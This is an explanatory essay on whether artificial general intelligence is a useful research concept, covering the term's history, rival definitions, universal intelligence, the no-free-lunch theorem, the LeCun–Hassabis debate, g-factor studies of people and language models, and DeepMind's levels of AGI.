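# Whether artificial general intelligence is a useful concept for AI research

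## What AGI means and why the term was coined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad competence, usually one that could match people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether the idea is sound enough to guide a research field. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defends the idea and holds that human brains are "extremely general". The Decoder reported their exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

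### Narrow AI and the field's first ambition

For most of the field's history, AI programs were what is now usually called narrow AI, systems built for a single task or a small family of tasks, such as reading postcodes or playing chess. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel also list medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem proving, and grant that some of these programs are extremely successful. But the programs cannot transfer their skills to other tasks. A program that beats a grandmaster cannot use any of that skill to diagnose a patient, so a team that wants a diagnostic program has to start again.

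General intelligence was AI's original focus, according to Pennachin and Goertzel, who describe several attempts at it. The General Problem Solver split a goal into subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and some puzzles in which letters stand for digits, but it could not learn, and Pennachin and Goertzel doubt that such puzzles count as general problems at all. In the mid-1980s, Doug Lenat's Cyc project set out to write down all of human common sense in formal logic. It produced a useful database and a specialised reasoning engine, but drifted away from the original aim. Japan's Fifth Generation project also failed. Pennachin and Goertzel attribute this to its lack of an underlying theory of mind, but they think most researchers concluded that integrated systems were a bad idea in themselves.

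By the end of the 1990s, the ambition to build thinking machines had become slightly disreputable. Pennachin and Goertzel complain that colleagues treated it like a plan for a perpetual motion machine. Goertzel later told Musser, in the September 2026 Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in those years was seen as "a nutcase."

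A serious disagreement about method underlay the social one. Researchers who built narrow programs could reply that they were also working on general intelligence, one piece at a time. Pennachin and Goertzel accepted this only in part. They argued that the best way to build one mental ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated mind, so combining excellent narrow programs might never produce a general one. If they were right, people who wanted a general system had to work on it directly.

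Neither side of that argument describes how large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, came about. Their training begins with a single narrow task, predicting the next word of a text, yet they end up able to do many things that nobody trained them for individually. Developers neither assembled them from narrow programs nor designed them as the sort of integrated mind that Pennachin and Goertzel had in view. Pennachin and Goertzel did write, however, that AGI might arrive by methods unrelated to anything in their book.

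### How the term arose

The earliest known use of the phrase is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each set off an arms race too fast for any government to control. By AGI he meant machines that match or outdo the human brain "in complexity and speed," acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems would have to be able to run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle, but they would not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud chose this standard because people, more than materials or machinery, limit how fast a state can arm itself. They get tired, go home and object to senseless wars, so machines that could replace them would remove that limit.

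Gubrud coined the term in a 1997 paper that compared machines with human labour. A second group independently arrived at the same phrase about five years later, and used it to draw a contrast with narrow AI. Histories of the term sometimes confuse the two origins. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, wrote that the 1997 coinage captured a contrast with expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules within a narrow field), but Gubrud's paper does not draw that contrast.

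Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He thought their working title, "Real AI," was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence." Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. The obvious alternative was "strong AI," which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. But its natural opposite, "weak AI," would be an odd and rather insulting name for Deep Blue, the program that had beaten the world chess champion. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up the contrasting term "narrow AI" from Kurzweil.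 Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, when someone pointed it out to him.

Besides its closeness to "AI," the new phrase appealed because it recalled the g factor, the common statistical factor behind people's correlated scores on different mental tests. Goertzel acknowledged its faults. "Artificial" suggests a tool, which was not quite the intention. "Intelligence" has no agreed meaning, and Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter once collected more than seventy definitions of it. Goertzel also wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, and that each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. Pennachin and Goertzel had gone further in the book itself, writing that human intelligence "is not all that general." LeCun's main complaint about the term had therefore appeared almost twenty years before he made it, in the book that launched the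 term. It did not trouble the editors because they saw generality as a matter of degree.

Springer published Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* in November 2006, with a 2007 copyright date. The publisher's description presents the title as a name for an existing, low-profile body of research that had lacked one. It distinguishes this research by its explicit attempt to engineer general intelligence in the short term. The description also quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as saying that the rest of the field had so far produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains."

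The term AGI originally let a small group of researchers distinguish their work from other AI research without claiming that the other research wasn't real AI. A vague term can be good enough for that. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume, describe AGI as research and development that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, and leave the precise definition to the field as one of its open problems. That description is enough for a conference organiser, who only has to decide which papers belong and doesn't need to know what would count as achieving AGI.

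### What people mean by it now

Later definitions mostly describe a machine and no longer a kind of work. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a critique of the concept with LeCun among its authors, sort them by two questions. Must the system already be able to do the tasks, or is it enough that it can learn them? And which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things that humans can do? Three well-known definitions give quite different answers:

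- OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."
- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) ask for the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult."
- François Chollet (2019) looks at how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

A single system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. A system trained at enormous expense on each of several thousand occupations, until it did most paid work better than people, would meet OpenAI's standard but might still be a very poor learner by Chollet's. A fast learner that had not yet learned an occupation would meet Chollet's standard but not OpenAI's. A system with an educated adult's mind and no body could satisfy Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but be unable to do physical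 work such as repairing a burst pipe.

People also confuse breadth of ability with level of ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" really mean superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in most or all respects. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from a US military university's press, treats the two terms as synonyms. Yet a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, and Agüera y Arcas thinks the first large language models were already general even though they were barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig argued on those grounds in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees, arguing that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. Bach and Agüera y Arcas could agree about everything the models do and still disagree about which feature of a mind "general" should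 describe.

The term has since spread from the conferences to companies, courts and governments. Companies such as OpenAI took it up in the 2010s, according to the AI Now Institute. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said the money would support building AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI included the claim that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI, according to Fletcher and Khan's *Pathways to AGI* (2026). The Biden and Trump administrations both backed American firms in what the AI Now Institute calls a race to AGI. At the United Nations, Glenn urged governments to settle the starting conditions for AGI and plan a global system for overseeing it, in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*.

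In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The field has no generally accepted test for AGI. The Verge's *It's the great AGI rebrand* reports that some other executives have replaced the term with newer ones.

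A contract or court ruling that depends on whether a system is AGI needs a criterion that a judge could apply. Legg's phrase did not include one, and that vagueness is a bigger problem in these settings than it was in 2002.

### The word, the concept, the goal and the research

An argument about whether AGI is "useful" can be about the term, the concept, the goal or the research. The term is a three-word label with a history and a reputation. The concept is the idea that a machine can be general, perhaps as general as a person. The goal, which a company or a whole field might adopt, is to build such a machine. The research is the daily work on systems that can handle many kinds of task, and it could go on under any name.

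A researcher can reject both the term AGI and the concept and still do the research, as Yann LeCun does. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he said that his group at Meta did not like the term because human intelligence "is actually quite specialized." They called their work Advanced Machine Intelligence, which involved building systems that learn how the world works from sensory input, have a lasting memory, and can plan and reason. He has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to build them. Fortune (2025) reported that it was seeking a valuation of about $3.5 billion before its launch, and Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* gives its aim as reasoning and planning at the level of human intelligence. LeCun would not call such a system general. But memory, planning and a grasp of the physical world are useful for a huge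 range of tasks, and the people who needed a new name in 2002 would easily have recognised the project as their kind of work.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, keeps the concept of AGI but changes the label. His October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI uses "powerful AI" because he dislikes the term AGI, as Krohn (2024) notes in *The Anthropic CEO's Techno-Utopia*. *Dario Amodei's Vision*, by e-Discovery Team, finds the two ideas quite similar.

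Someone might accept that general intelligence is real and still think it a bad goal, because it is dangerous or because it draws effort away from better ones. Research can also produce useful results without reaching the goal. Pennachin and Goertzel admitted that none of the approaches in their book had been very successful as AGI, though several had proved useful in specialised applications. Evidence about the word, the concept, the goal or the research should therefore be applied to the others with care. Neither salesmen's misuse of the word nor a good result from a laboratory with "AGI" in its mission statement would settle whether general intelligence is real.

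### What "useful" could mean

A research concept can be useful in at least four ways. It may pick out something real, so that the systems it covers share more than a label. It may be measurable, so that two people applying the same definition to the same system would reach the same verdict. It may help researchers choose better projects than they otherwise would. Or it may support predictions, so that someone who learns that a system is an AGI could infer something not already in the definition, such as how the system will handle an unfamiliar task or how it will affect wages.

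Definitions of AGI vary partly because people designed them for different purposes. Gubrud wanted to predict how an arms race would go, Chollet wanted something he could measure, and Goertzel and Pennachin wanted to draw researchers towards a neglected problem.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose their own criteria for a definition of AGI. It should be feasible, meaning that what it describes is possible in theory; internally consistent, meaning that what it calls general really is general; and assessable, with a clear measure of progress that also suggests subgoals. These criteria are sensible for a goal, but they leave out prediction, and a definition could be inconsistent and still predict well. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition, among other things, for not being general, because it covers only economically valuable work. A labour ministry that wanted to know which jobs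 were at risk could use that definition just as well without the word "general".

A definition of AGI can be easy to check without describing general intelligence, or the reverse. Fletcher and Khan describe a reported understanding between Microsoft and OpenAI under which AGI would require $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check that once the parties had agreed which profits to count, but it doesn't describe a property of a mind. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence scores an agent by its success across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. This gives general ability an exact mathematical definition, but Legg and Hutter acknowledged that practical problems would have to be solved before the formula could become a test that someone could run.

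## Whether general intelligence is one real thing

The boldest claim for AGI as a scientific concept is that general systems are a distinct kind. Goertzel (2014) called this the core AGI hypothesis in *Artificial General Intelligence*. It holds that building and studying systems with very broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is fundamentally different from building and studying narrow ones. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, had already said that such a system would have skills that belong to no particular field and let it acquire knowledge in any of them, or "the ability to learn anything."

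A programmable computer differs in kind from an adding machine. Making an adding machine faster does not make it programmable, while even a slow programmable computer can run any program that fits in its memory. If general intelligence resembles programmability, researchers have something definite to find. But it might be more like physical fitness, which helps with most sports but is a summary of the state of the heart, lungs, muscles and much else. Some people are fitter than others, but no sharp line separates the fit from the unfit.

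### The universal intelligence formula

To define universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, picture an agent, which could be a person, a dog or a program, that repeatedly acts on its surroundings and gets back an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

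- π is the agent, a rule that gives its next action (or the odds of each action) from everything that has happened to it so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the odds of each observation and reward. A game of chess is one environment, and guessing the results of coin tosses is another.
- E is the set of all environments whose odds a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
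- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

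The weights come from Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter point out that a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, yet intelligence tests treat 10 as correct. They want their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity.

Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It collects nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and the program can do nothing elsewhere. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because simple regularities turn up almost everywhere. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human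 brain is set up to process input from the human senses.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one that does a job requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those keep running, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever stop. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is uncomputable for the same reason. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a large sample of randomly generated environments, with a measure of complexity that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

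The reference computer causes more trouble. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so changing the reference computer changes the environments' weights. Legg and Hutter knew this, and expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference computer was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that, without such a restriction, AIXI can score as close as you like to the minimum when the weights come from a reference computer other than its own, and any computable agent can score as close as you like to the maximum. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights, though it supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments.

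Even if researchers agreed on a reference computer, the formula would not show that general intelligence is one thing. It is a weighted average, and an average can be calculated whether or not the scores in it are related. The formula also does not support the core AGI hypothesis, since its scale runs from an agent that acts at random up to AIXI with no break at which agents become general.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

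Goldfeder and colleagues make a more basic objection to AGI, which is that nothing could be truly general. They cite David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no search method beats any other when you average their results over all possible problems.

For example, suppose three boxes, A, B and C, each hold a 0 or a 1, and a searcher wants to find a 1 by opening as few boxes as possible. There are eight ways to fill the boxes.

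| A | B | C | Boxes opened, in the order A, B, C | Boxes opened, in the order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no 1 to find | no 1 to find |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both columns add up to 11, so each order opens an average of 11/7 boxes, or about 1.57, over the seven cases that contain a 1. The four remaining orders give the same average. Adjusting the search along the way doesn't help either, because a searcher who is still looking has seen only 0s, and when all eight cases are equally likely, a 0 in one box carries no information about the others.

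Now suppose the numbers never decrease from A to B to C, which leaves only 000, 001, 011 and 111. If there is a 1, a searcher who opens C first finds it at once, while a searcher who goes in the order A, B, C opens two boxes on average. One order is now better than the other because it suits the structure of these problems.

*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) restates an earlier result by Igel and Toussaint that all methods do equally well if and only if any two functions that are rearrangements of each other are equally likely. In the example, 001 and 100 are rearrangements of each other. The full list contains both, but the structured list contains only 001, so the methods no longer do equally well.

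In machine learning, the no-free-lunch theorem assumes that every possible labelling of the data is equally likely, which amounts to supposing that the world has no patterns. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that training examples would then give no evidence about future examples. Under that assumption, people couldn't learn anything either. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for any real situation. In response to the objection, Legg and Hutter argued that the theorem doesn't apply to their formula because it gives simpler environments more weight. They allowed that another theorem might limit what computable agents can achieve, but knew of none.

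Real data has a lot of structure, and different fields share some of it. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random. They then rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for pictures. The tables had no spatial layout for these networks to exploit, but the networks still learned well enough for the team to prove guarantees about their accuracy on new cases. Language models also preferred simple number sequences, even before training. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple solutions can handle many real problems.

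A preference for simplicity is of limited help on its own. Everitt and colleagues proved that if simpler functions are more likely, some search methods beat others, but no computable method can do much better than random search at finding a function's highest point. For example, a function that is 0 everywhere except at one spot is very simple to describe, but it gives a searcher little information about where that spot is. Broad learners must therefore owe their success to more specific patterns in the world than simplicity alone.

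The theorem rules out a learner that does well without assuming anything, but it allows one that does well on most of the problems people will ever meet. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system which spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks will have almost none left for each. That holds if each task needs its own share, but not if the same learning serves many tasks. Someone who learns arithmetic for carpentry, for example, doesn't have to learn it again for bookkeeping. A later section covers their separate argument that specialised systems will win in practice.

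### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis also debated whether human intelligence is general. LeCun objected that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers specialised. He said on a podcast that we suck at chess because we lack the memory to explore enough of the possible moves, and that other animals beat us at other tasks. Sullivan, in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, quotes his further argument that people seem general to themselves because they consider only the problems they can imagine, and there are many they cannot.

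Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reports that he accepted the no-free-lunch theorem, and with it that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it is learning. But he argued that a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He had in mind the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, and said that human brains and today's large AI models approximate one. On chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

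Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in print two months later, by which time Elon Musk had made the same accusation as Hassabis. They wrote that they were not confusing universal intelligence with the ability to adapt to any computable task, because they deny that people have either. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say it wouldn't matter if they were. They argue that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

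LeCun's side is right that a human brain can handle only a sliver of all possible rules. A rule that assigns a yes or a no to every combination of forty yes-or-no facts must cover about a trillion combinations. Nearly all such rules have no description much shorter than the full list of a trillion answers, so no brain could hold many of them. But nearly all of them are also patternless, so no machine could learn them from examples either. If generality required mastering them, no finite system could be general, and the term would not distinguish a person from a pocket calculator.

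LeCun's own examples weaken the argument about imagination, because they are problems that people can imagine. We know that bats navigate by echoes and that computers search more chess positions than we do. People may have other blind spots they can't detect, but nobody can count those, so they can't support a conclusion about how narrow the human mind is.

People are not the best chess players, but that shows only the limits of their skill at chess, not how broad their abilities are. Legg and Hutter had used chess to illustrate human adaptability. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. Goldfeder and colleagues would reply that a computer easily passes the level Kasparov could reach by adapting. That is true, but Kasparov is still far more adaptable than Deep Blue.

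Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines also fails, at least as a reason to call brains general. A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper can run any computer program, and so can a 1980s home computer if you keep adding memory. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* observes that AGI researchers are plainly not looking for such abilities, since ordinary computers already have them. Running any program is much easier than finding the right one. A machine could in principle learn a computable pattern by trying every program in turn, but the possible programs of 300 bits outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. LeCun's side is right that limits on time and memory decide whether brains are general.

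Aircraft and physics are better evidence for Hassabis's view. People are good at things that can't have mattered to their ancestors' survival, so the abilities evolution gave them must carry over to very different tasks. Shared structure between tasks would explain this, since throwing a spear and flying a plane involve some of the same physics. LeCun could accept all of this, and a paper he co-authored says that people have an incredible ability to adapt within a range. By the end of the exchange, both men had granted that human minds are somewhat specialised and remarkably adaptable, but they still disagreed over whether "general" is a fair word for that.

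### The g factor in people

In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying quantity, general intelligence or g, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the research since then. The pattern has held up across many sets of tests, populations and cultures. One factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores, and it predicts how well people do at school and work, as well as their health. When researchers extract g from two quite different sets of tests, the two versions correlate almost perfectly (above 0.95).

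These figures come from factor analysis or its close relative, principal component analysis. Both start from a table of correlations between tests. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between people. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, that sum captures a share of (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. Five tests that all correlate at 0.5 give (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%. The percentage is another measure of how strongly the tests correlate, so it can't explain why they do.

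Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that would cause the pattern. Spearman thought this capacity might be a kind of mental energy, and later researchers proposed mental speed or a particular brain network. But the same correlations could arise without a single capacity. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small processes, and that scores correlate because different tests share some of them. Another theory is that abilities help each other grow during childhood, as when better reading leads to a larger vocabulary.

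Some psychologists doubt that intelligence tests measure anything fixed. Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison thinks they reflect a culture's current values and conditions, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Teenagers today can pass calculus, which people a few centuries ago could not have done, but Lupyan doesn't think this makes them more intelligent than their ancestors.

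The larger problem for AGI is that g describes differences between people, while "general" in AGI describes the range of things one system can do. If everyone were equally good at everything, intelligence test scores would not vary and there would be no g to find, even though each person's abilities would be fully general. Conversely, a strong g among people who could only do arithmetic and crosswords would not show whether they could do anything else.

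### A common factor in AI models

Researchers have run the same analysis on AI models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as a mental test. They nearly always find that a single factor dominates. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) adds a large new sample to earlier results by Ilić and Gignac (2024) and by Ruan and colleagues (2024). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Krakauer's sample is the smallest, because only 19 of the 39 models collected had scores on all five main tests.

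| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of the variation that tests share) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor in public leaderboard data. The one partial exception is a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which Kearns summarises. They needed three factors, the largest of which covered 33% of the shared variation, though the scores still tended to rise and fall together.

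These figures are higher than the ones for people, but that doesn't show that models are more general than people, because the samples range from small, weak models to some of the best of their day. Human scores would also correlate more strongly if psychologists gave one set of tests to everyone from toddlers to professors. Krakauer addressed part of this problem by removing the average improvement in scores over time. Models that were good for their date on one test were also good for their date on the others, and the factor still accounted for 77%.

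Kearns suspects that the factor is mostly a stand-in for scale, meaning the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a model. Bigger models do better at nearly everything, so size alone could make all the scores rise together. The evidence is mixed. In Kearns's data, size accounts for a little under half of the variation in the main factor. Controlling for size lowers the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the correlation remains. Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and allows scores to rise with it along an S-shaped curve, replaces the one dominant factor with two large ones, covering 41% and 36% of the shared variation. But allowing for the curve without including size gives almost the same split. The single factor in these data therefore depends a good deal on the curve the analyst assumes, and less on whether the analyst accounts for size.

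Even if scale explained the whole factor, different abilities would still have a common cause, because adding parameters and training data would improve many of them together. That is an important fact about language models, and developers rely on it. But the common cause would be a resource rather than a faculty of general intelligence that some models have and others lack.

Krakauer also reports that the factor has weakened as developers began training models specifically for reasoning. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The second figure rests on only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a change in structure. Ceiling effects may also explain some of the drop. When every new model gets nearly full marks on an old test, the small remaining differences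 are mostly noise, and correlations fall.

Krakauer then removed the common factor and found that most of the remaining correlations between five tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce an average of about −0.25, because when five tests count about equally towards the common factor, what is left of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. The average is therefore not good evidence that models get better at one skill by getting worse at another. The individual pairs are more informative, because competition mathematics goes with graduate-level science questions and school arithmetic goes with writing code, so there seem to be narrower groups of skills beneath the general one.

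All these studies compare language models only with one another, mostly on written questions with checkable answers. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* makes the related criticism that so many benchmarks measure the same thing. If the sample also included a few hundred chess engines, translation programs and robot controllers, much of the common factor would probably disappear. The factor is good evidence that skills occur together in systems built like these language models, but it can't show that they must occur together in any intelligent system.

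### Phlogiston and word processors

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She thinks different problems require different abilities, some of which work against each other. Young children's minds change very quickly, which makes them fast, flexible learners but poor long-term planners. She expects machines to face similar trade-offs.

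Gopnik's example is a good argument against a mind that is best at everything. It is a weaker argument against a common factor, because abilities can trade off against each other and still be positively correlated. A sprinter who trains for marathons will lose some speed, but people who run fast over one distance are usually faster than average over the other.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. In an October 2025 post that 4gravitons quotes, she calls general intelligence an outmoded concept that refers to nothing real, and says that a richer scientific account can better explain everything the concept is used to explain. 4gravitons interprets that account as treating intelligence as a range of separate capabilities, which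 different minds have in different combinations.

Chemists gave up phlogiston because it conflicted with the evidence (metals get heavier when they burn) and because oxygen explained more. The comparison with phlogiston suits psychological g, for which nobody has found a mechanism that most researchers accept. It is less apt for general ability as a summary of performance. Ruan and colleagues reduced models' scores on seven benchmarks to three numbers, the first of which carried most of the information, and used them to predict results on complex tasks outside those seven. A list of unconnected capabilities would have given no grounds for such a prediction. To replace the idea of general ability, a richer account would also have to explain why so many capabilities rise together.

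4gravitons accepts much of Vallor's case as science but replies that AGI makes sense as an economic term. "Word processor" doesn't name a natural kind either, since handling text involves many different operations, and people still get paid to write. But everyone knows what a word processor is, and the machines transformed office work without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. Similarly, AGI could be a machine that does enough mental tasks for employers to use it instead of hiring people. The argument requires only that a fair number of those tasks come bundled together, which the benchmark studies support for language models.

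This reply keeps the term but gives up the core AGI hypothesis. If AGI is a product category, it need not rest on any one principle, and a collection of narrow programs would qualify if customers found it good enough. 4gravitons also warns that the idea of general intelligence can't simply be extended to any future machine, and that this limits what superintelligence could be like. A machine could replace most office workers without having a quantity called intelligence that its makers could keep raising without limit.

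### A difference in kind or in degree

None of this evidence establishes a difference in kind. Universal intelligence is a continuous scale, the no-free-lunch theorem makes generality relative to some set of problems, and the common factor in test scores has no threshold. The core AGI hypothesis could still be true. If it is, there should be a point at which a system that needed new engineering for each family of tasks starts to learn unfamiliar ones by itself. Researchers could look for that point by keeping whole families of tasks out of training and measuring how much help a system needs with them as it learns to do a wider range of other tasks. A sudden drop in the help needed would favour Goertzel's hypothesis, and a steady decline would favour a difference of degree.

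Large language models are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because they gained their breadth from training on a single narrow task. Goertzel could answer that these models don't yet generalise strongly enough to count, or that the move from one program per task to one model for many tasks was itself the change in kind. The second answer has some merit, because a team that trains one model for everything works differently from a team that builds a chess program, and has different concerns, such as whether improving one skill will damage another.

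Most research on generality relies only on the facts that real problems share structure and that systems differ in how far their learning carries over from one problem to another. It doesn't require general systems to differ in kind from narrow ones. A laboratory can test whether training on mathematics improves a model's legal reasoning, and try to strengthen the effect, without deciding whether general intelligence is a single thing. But if generality is a matter of degree, researchers can't assume that a system that does well on today's tests will also do well on an unrelated one, so they have to check each new family of tasks.

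## Measuring machines against people

If general ability is a matter of degree, anyone who claims progress towards AGI needs a scale. Most of the proposed scales compare machines with people, but they differ in which people and tasks they use and how they combine the results. Those choices can determine whether a machine counts as an AGI.

### DeepMind's levels

The best-known scale, from Google DeepMind (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, *Position*, 2023), rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks it does that well.

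| Level | Performance standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
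| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The ratings of general systems date from September 2023. A revision two years later renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but left those ratings unchanged.

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group. Morris and colleagues compare a machine only with adults who have the relevant skill, so the group changes with the task. For example, they would compare its English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the Competent level harder to reach than its name suggests. Hardly anyone who matches the median accountant also matches the median translator and the median radiologist. If the list of tasks includes many skilled occupations, no person would be rated Competent.

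A system must reach the standard on "most" cognitive tasks to earn a general rating, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A machine might be at the 95th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and no better than an unskilled person on the other 40. It would be an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an Emerging AGI if it means nine tenths. Morris and colleagues expected the right proportion to be very high but below 100%, and they declined to name a figure. They also didn't propose a benchmark, because they thought choosing the tasks would need a wider range of views than their own. Their levels give people a shared vocabulary, but two careful evaluators could still put the same machine on different levels.

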